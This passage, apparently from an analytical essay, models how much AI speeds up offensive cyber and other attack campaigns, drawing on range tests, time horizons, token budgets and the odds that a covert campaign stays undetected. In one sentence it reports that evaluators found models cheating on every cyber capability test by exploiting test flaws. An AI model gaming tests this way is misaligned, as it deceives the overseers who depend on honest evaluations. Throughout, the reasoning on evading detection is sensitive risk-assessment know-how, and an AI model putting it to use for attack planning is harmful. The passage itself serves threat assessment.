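The range gives both models the same score. Against defenders who need 20 hours to respond, one model would usually fail and the other would always succeed. Against the fastest defenders, both would almost always fail.

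This calculation assumes that detection depends only on time. A range also can't show how many of a model's suspicious acts would go undetected. AISI acknowledged that its earlier ranges had no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model could try one noisy method after another without consequence. An attacker trying to stay hidden might have to work more slowly or give up some methods. The time measured on a range may therefore be too short for a careful attack, and combining it with the detection rate of a quiet human intruder would overstate the danger.

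Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders, although these cost more and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are. Such a test should record when defenders first notice the attack, when they respond and what the attacker has achieved by then. Researchers could then estimate the chance of detection per hour and per act separately, and repeat the test with AI on both sides.

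### What the length of a task means

Another common measure is the time horizon, the length of the longest tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert needs for them. The horizon measures what AI can do without help. It doesn't give a speed-up factor, because a model with a three-hour horizon might complete a three-hour task in five minutes or in five hours.

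Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's definition of the horizon. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. This estimate applies to tasks that models complete with 80% reliability using no more than 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which exceeded this trend, mark the start of a faster one.

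The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives an absolute task length, from a study in which the AI safety firm Lyptus Research tested ten security professionals. With a budget of two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% success rate on tasks that take experts about three hours. Lyptus estimates that this task length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. These models are well behind those that solved Zero Energy, so three hours is too low for the best models of December 2026.

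The lengths also depend on how much computing the agent is allowed to use. AISI found that raising this limit changes both how capable agents appear and how fast they seem to improve. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens, about 29 times the limit AISI used to estimate the trend. An attacker will spend whatever the target is worth, so a horizon measured under a low limit can underestimate what a well-funded group could do.

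Calculating a speed-up also requires the time the model took. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how a program functions without its source code. AISI said that a human expert could need about 12 hours. That is a speed-up of about 70 times, but it comes from one success on one task. If this task makes up 12 hours of a 200-hour campaign, the stage formula gives c = 1.06 for the whole campaign.

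Failures reduce the speed-up further. Suppose an expert needs three hours for a task, and an AI agent takes 15 minutes but succeeds only half the time. Counting only the successes would give a c of 12. If the expert does the work by hand whenever the agent fails, the expected time is 0.25 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.75 hours, so c is 1.7. If the agent can instead retry until it succeeds, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the expected time is half an hour and c is 6. Attempts by the same model often fail for the same reason, so the true value is probably between 1.7 and 6.

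Some successes don't count either. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. If a model succeeds by exploiting a flaw in the test itself, the time it took isn't evidence of how long it would take to attack a real target.

### From task time to campaign time

Tests leave out some of the work in a campaign. The participants in the biology trial were given a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. The agents on Zero Energy started with network access and a clear goal. A real attacker has to choose a victim, find money or helpers, wait for replies and decide what to do with the results. The attacker may also start late, even when the technical work is quick. The PaperCut attacker began four days after the advisory.

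Testing can also underestimate the time saved. A person who works 40 hours a week needs slightly more than a week for 42.6 hours of work, while an agent that runs day and night finishes in less than two days. An agent that needs as many working hours as a person is therefore about four times as fast in calendar time, which is the time that a daily detection rate applies to. But much of this advantage disappears if the agent has to wait overnight for a person to approve steps.

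Researchers could close part of the gap by asking people to complete a whole harmless project, including ordering materials, and recording when each stage begins and ends. They could then see which tasks overlap and where people wait. Researchers need that information to tell whether a task is on the critical path, and they can't get it by timing the task alone.

### Entering a measured speed-up into a model

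A measured speed-up applies only to the stage of the attack that the test resembles. Suppose a trial finds that AI makes design work 2.2 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 6. Like the RAND results, this interval includes 1, so the speed-up is not statistically significant. It is better to run the model with many values across the interval and average the results, giving the most weight to those for values near 2.2, than to enter a single value. Entering only 2.2 would ignore the possibility that AI saves no time, and entering 1 would treat a non-significant result as proof that it saves none.

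The earlier 12-month plan has four months of learning and design, and a constant detection rate of 0.1 per month. Without AI, it stays hidden for the full 12 months with probability 30%. The next table shows the probability with AI for three values of the stage speed-up, and compares this plan with one in which AI speeds up 11 of the 12 months:

| Work that AI speeds up | 0.8 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast | 6 times as fast |
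|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of the 12 months | 27% | 37% | 42% |
| 11 of the 12 months | 23% | 55% | 75% |

In the first row, a very uncertain speed-up leads to a fairly narrow range of results, because eight months of the plan stay the same. A larger trial of design work would therefore not make the model much more accurate. In the second row, the same uncertainty matters much more. If the speed-up follows a lognormal distribution with this interval, the average probability is 37% for the first plan and 53% for the second.

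The values below 1 may deserve less weight than they have in the trial. An attacker who notices that AI is slowing the work down can stop using it, whereas a trial's results include all the lost time. But people are not always good at noticing, so a slowdown can't be ruled out.

An analyst must also avoid counting the same benefit twice. In the example of the 20 people, a doubling in speed accounts for the rise from two finishers to six under the Weibull model. An analyst who also tripled the number of capable attackers, because three times as many people finished, would count the four additional finishers twice. One solution is to estimate the speed-up only for people who could do the work without AI, such as experienced attackers, and to treat newly capable people as additional attackers.

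Finally, a measurement made with one generation of AI goes out of date quickly, as RAND's second study showed. But c doesn't necessarily double when the time horizon does, because longer horizons mainly let AI take over more of the work. In the table, this is the move from the first row to the second, which raises the probability of staying hidden from 37% to 55% even if the speed-up on each task remains 2.2.
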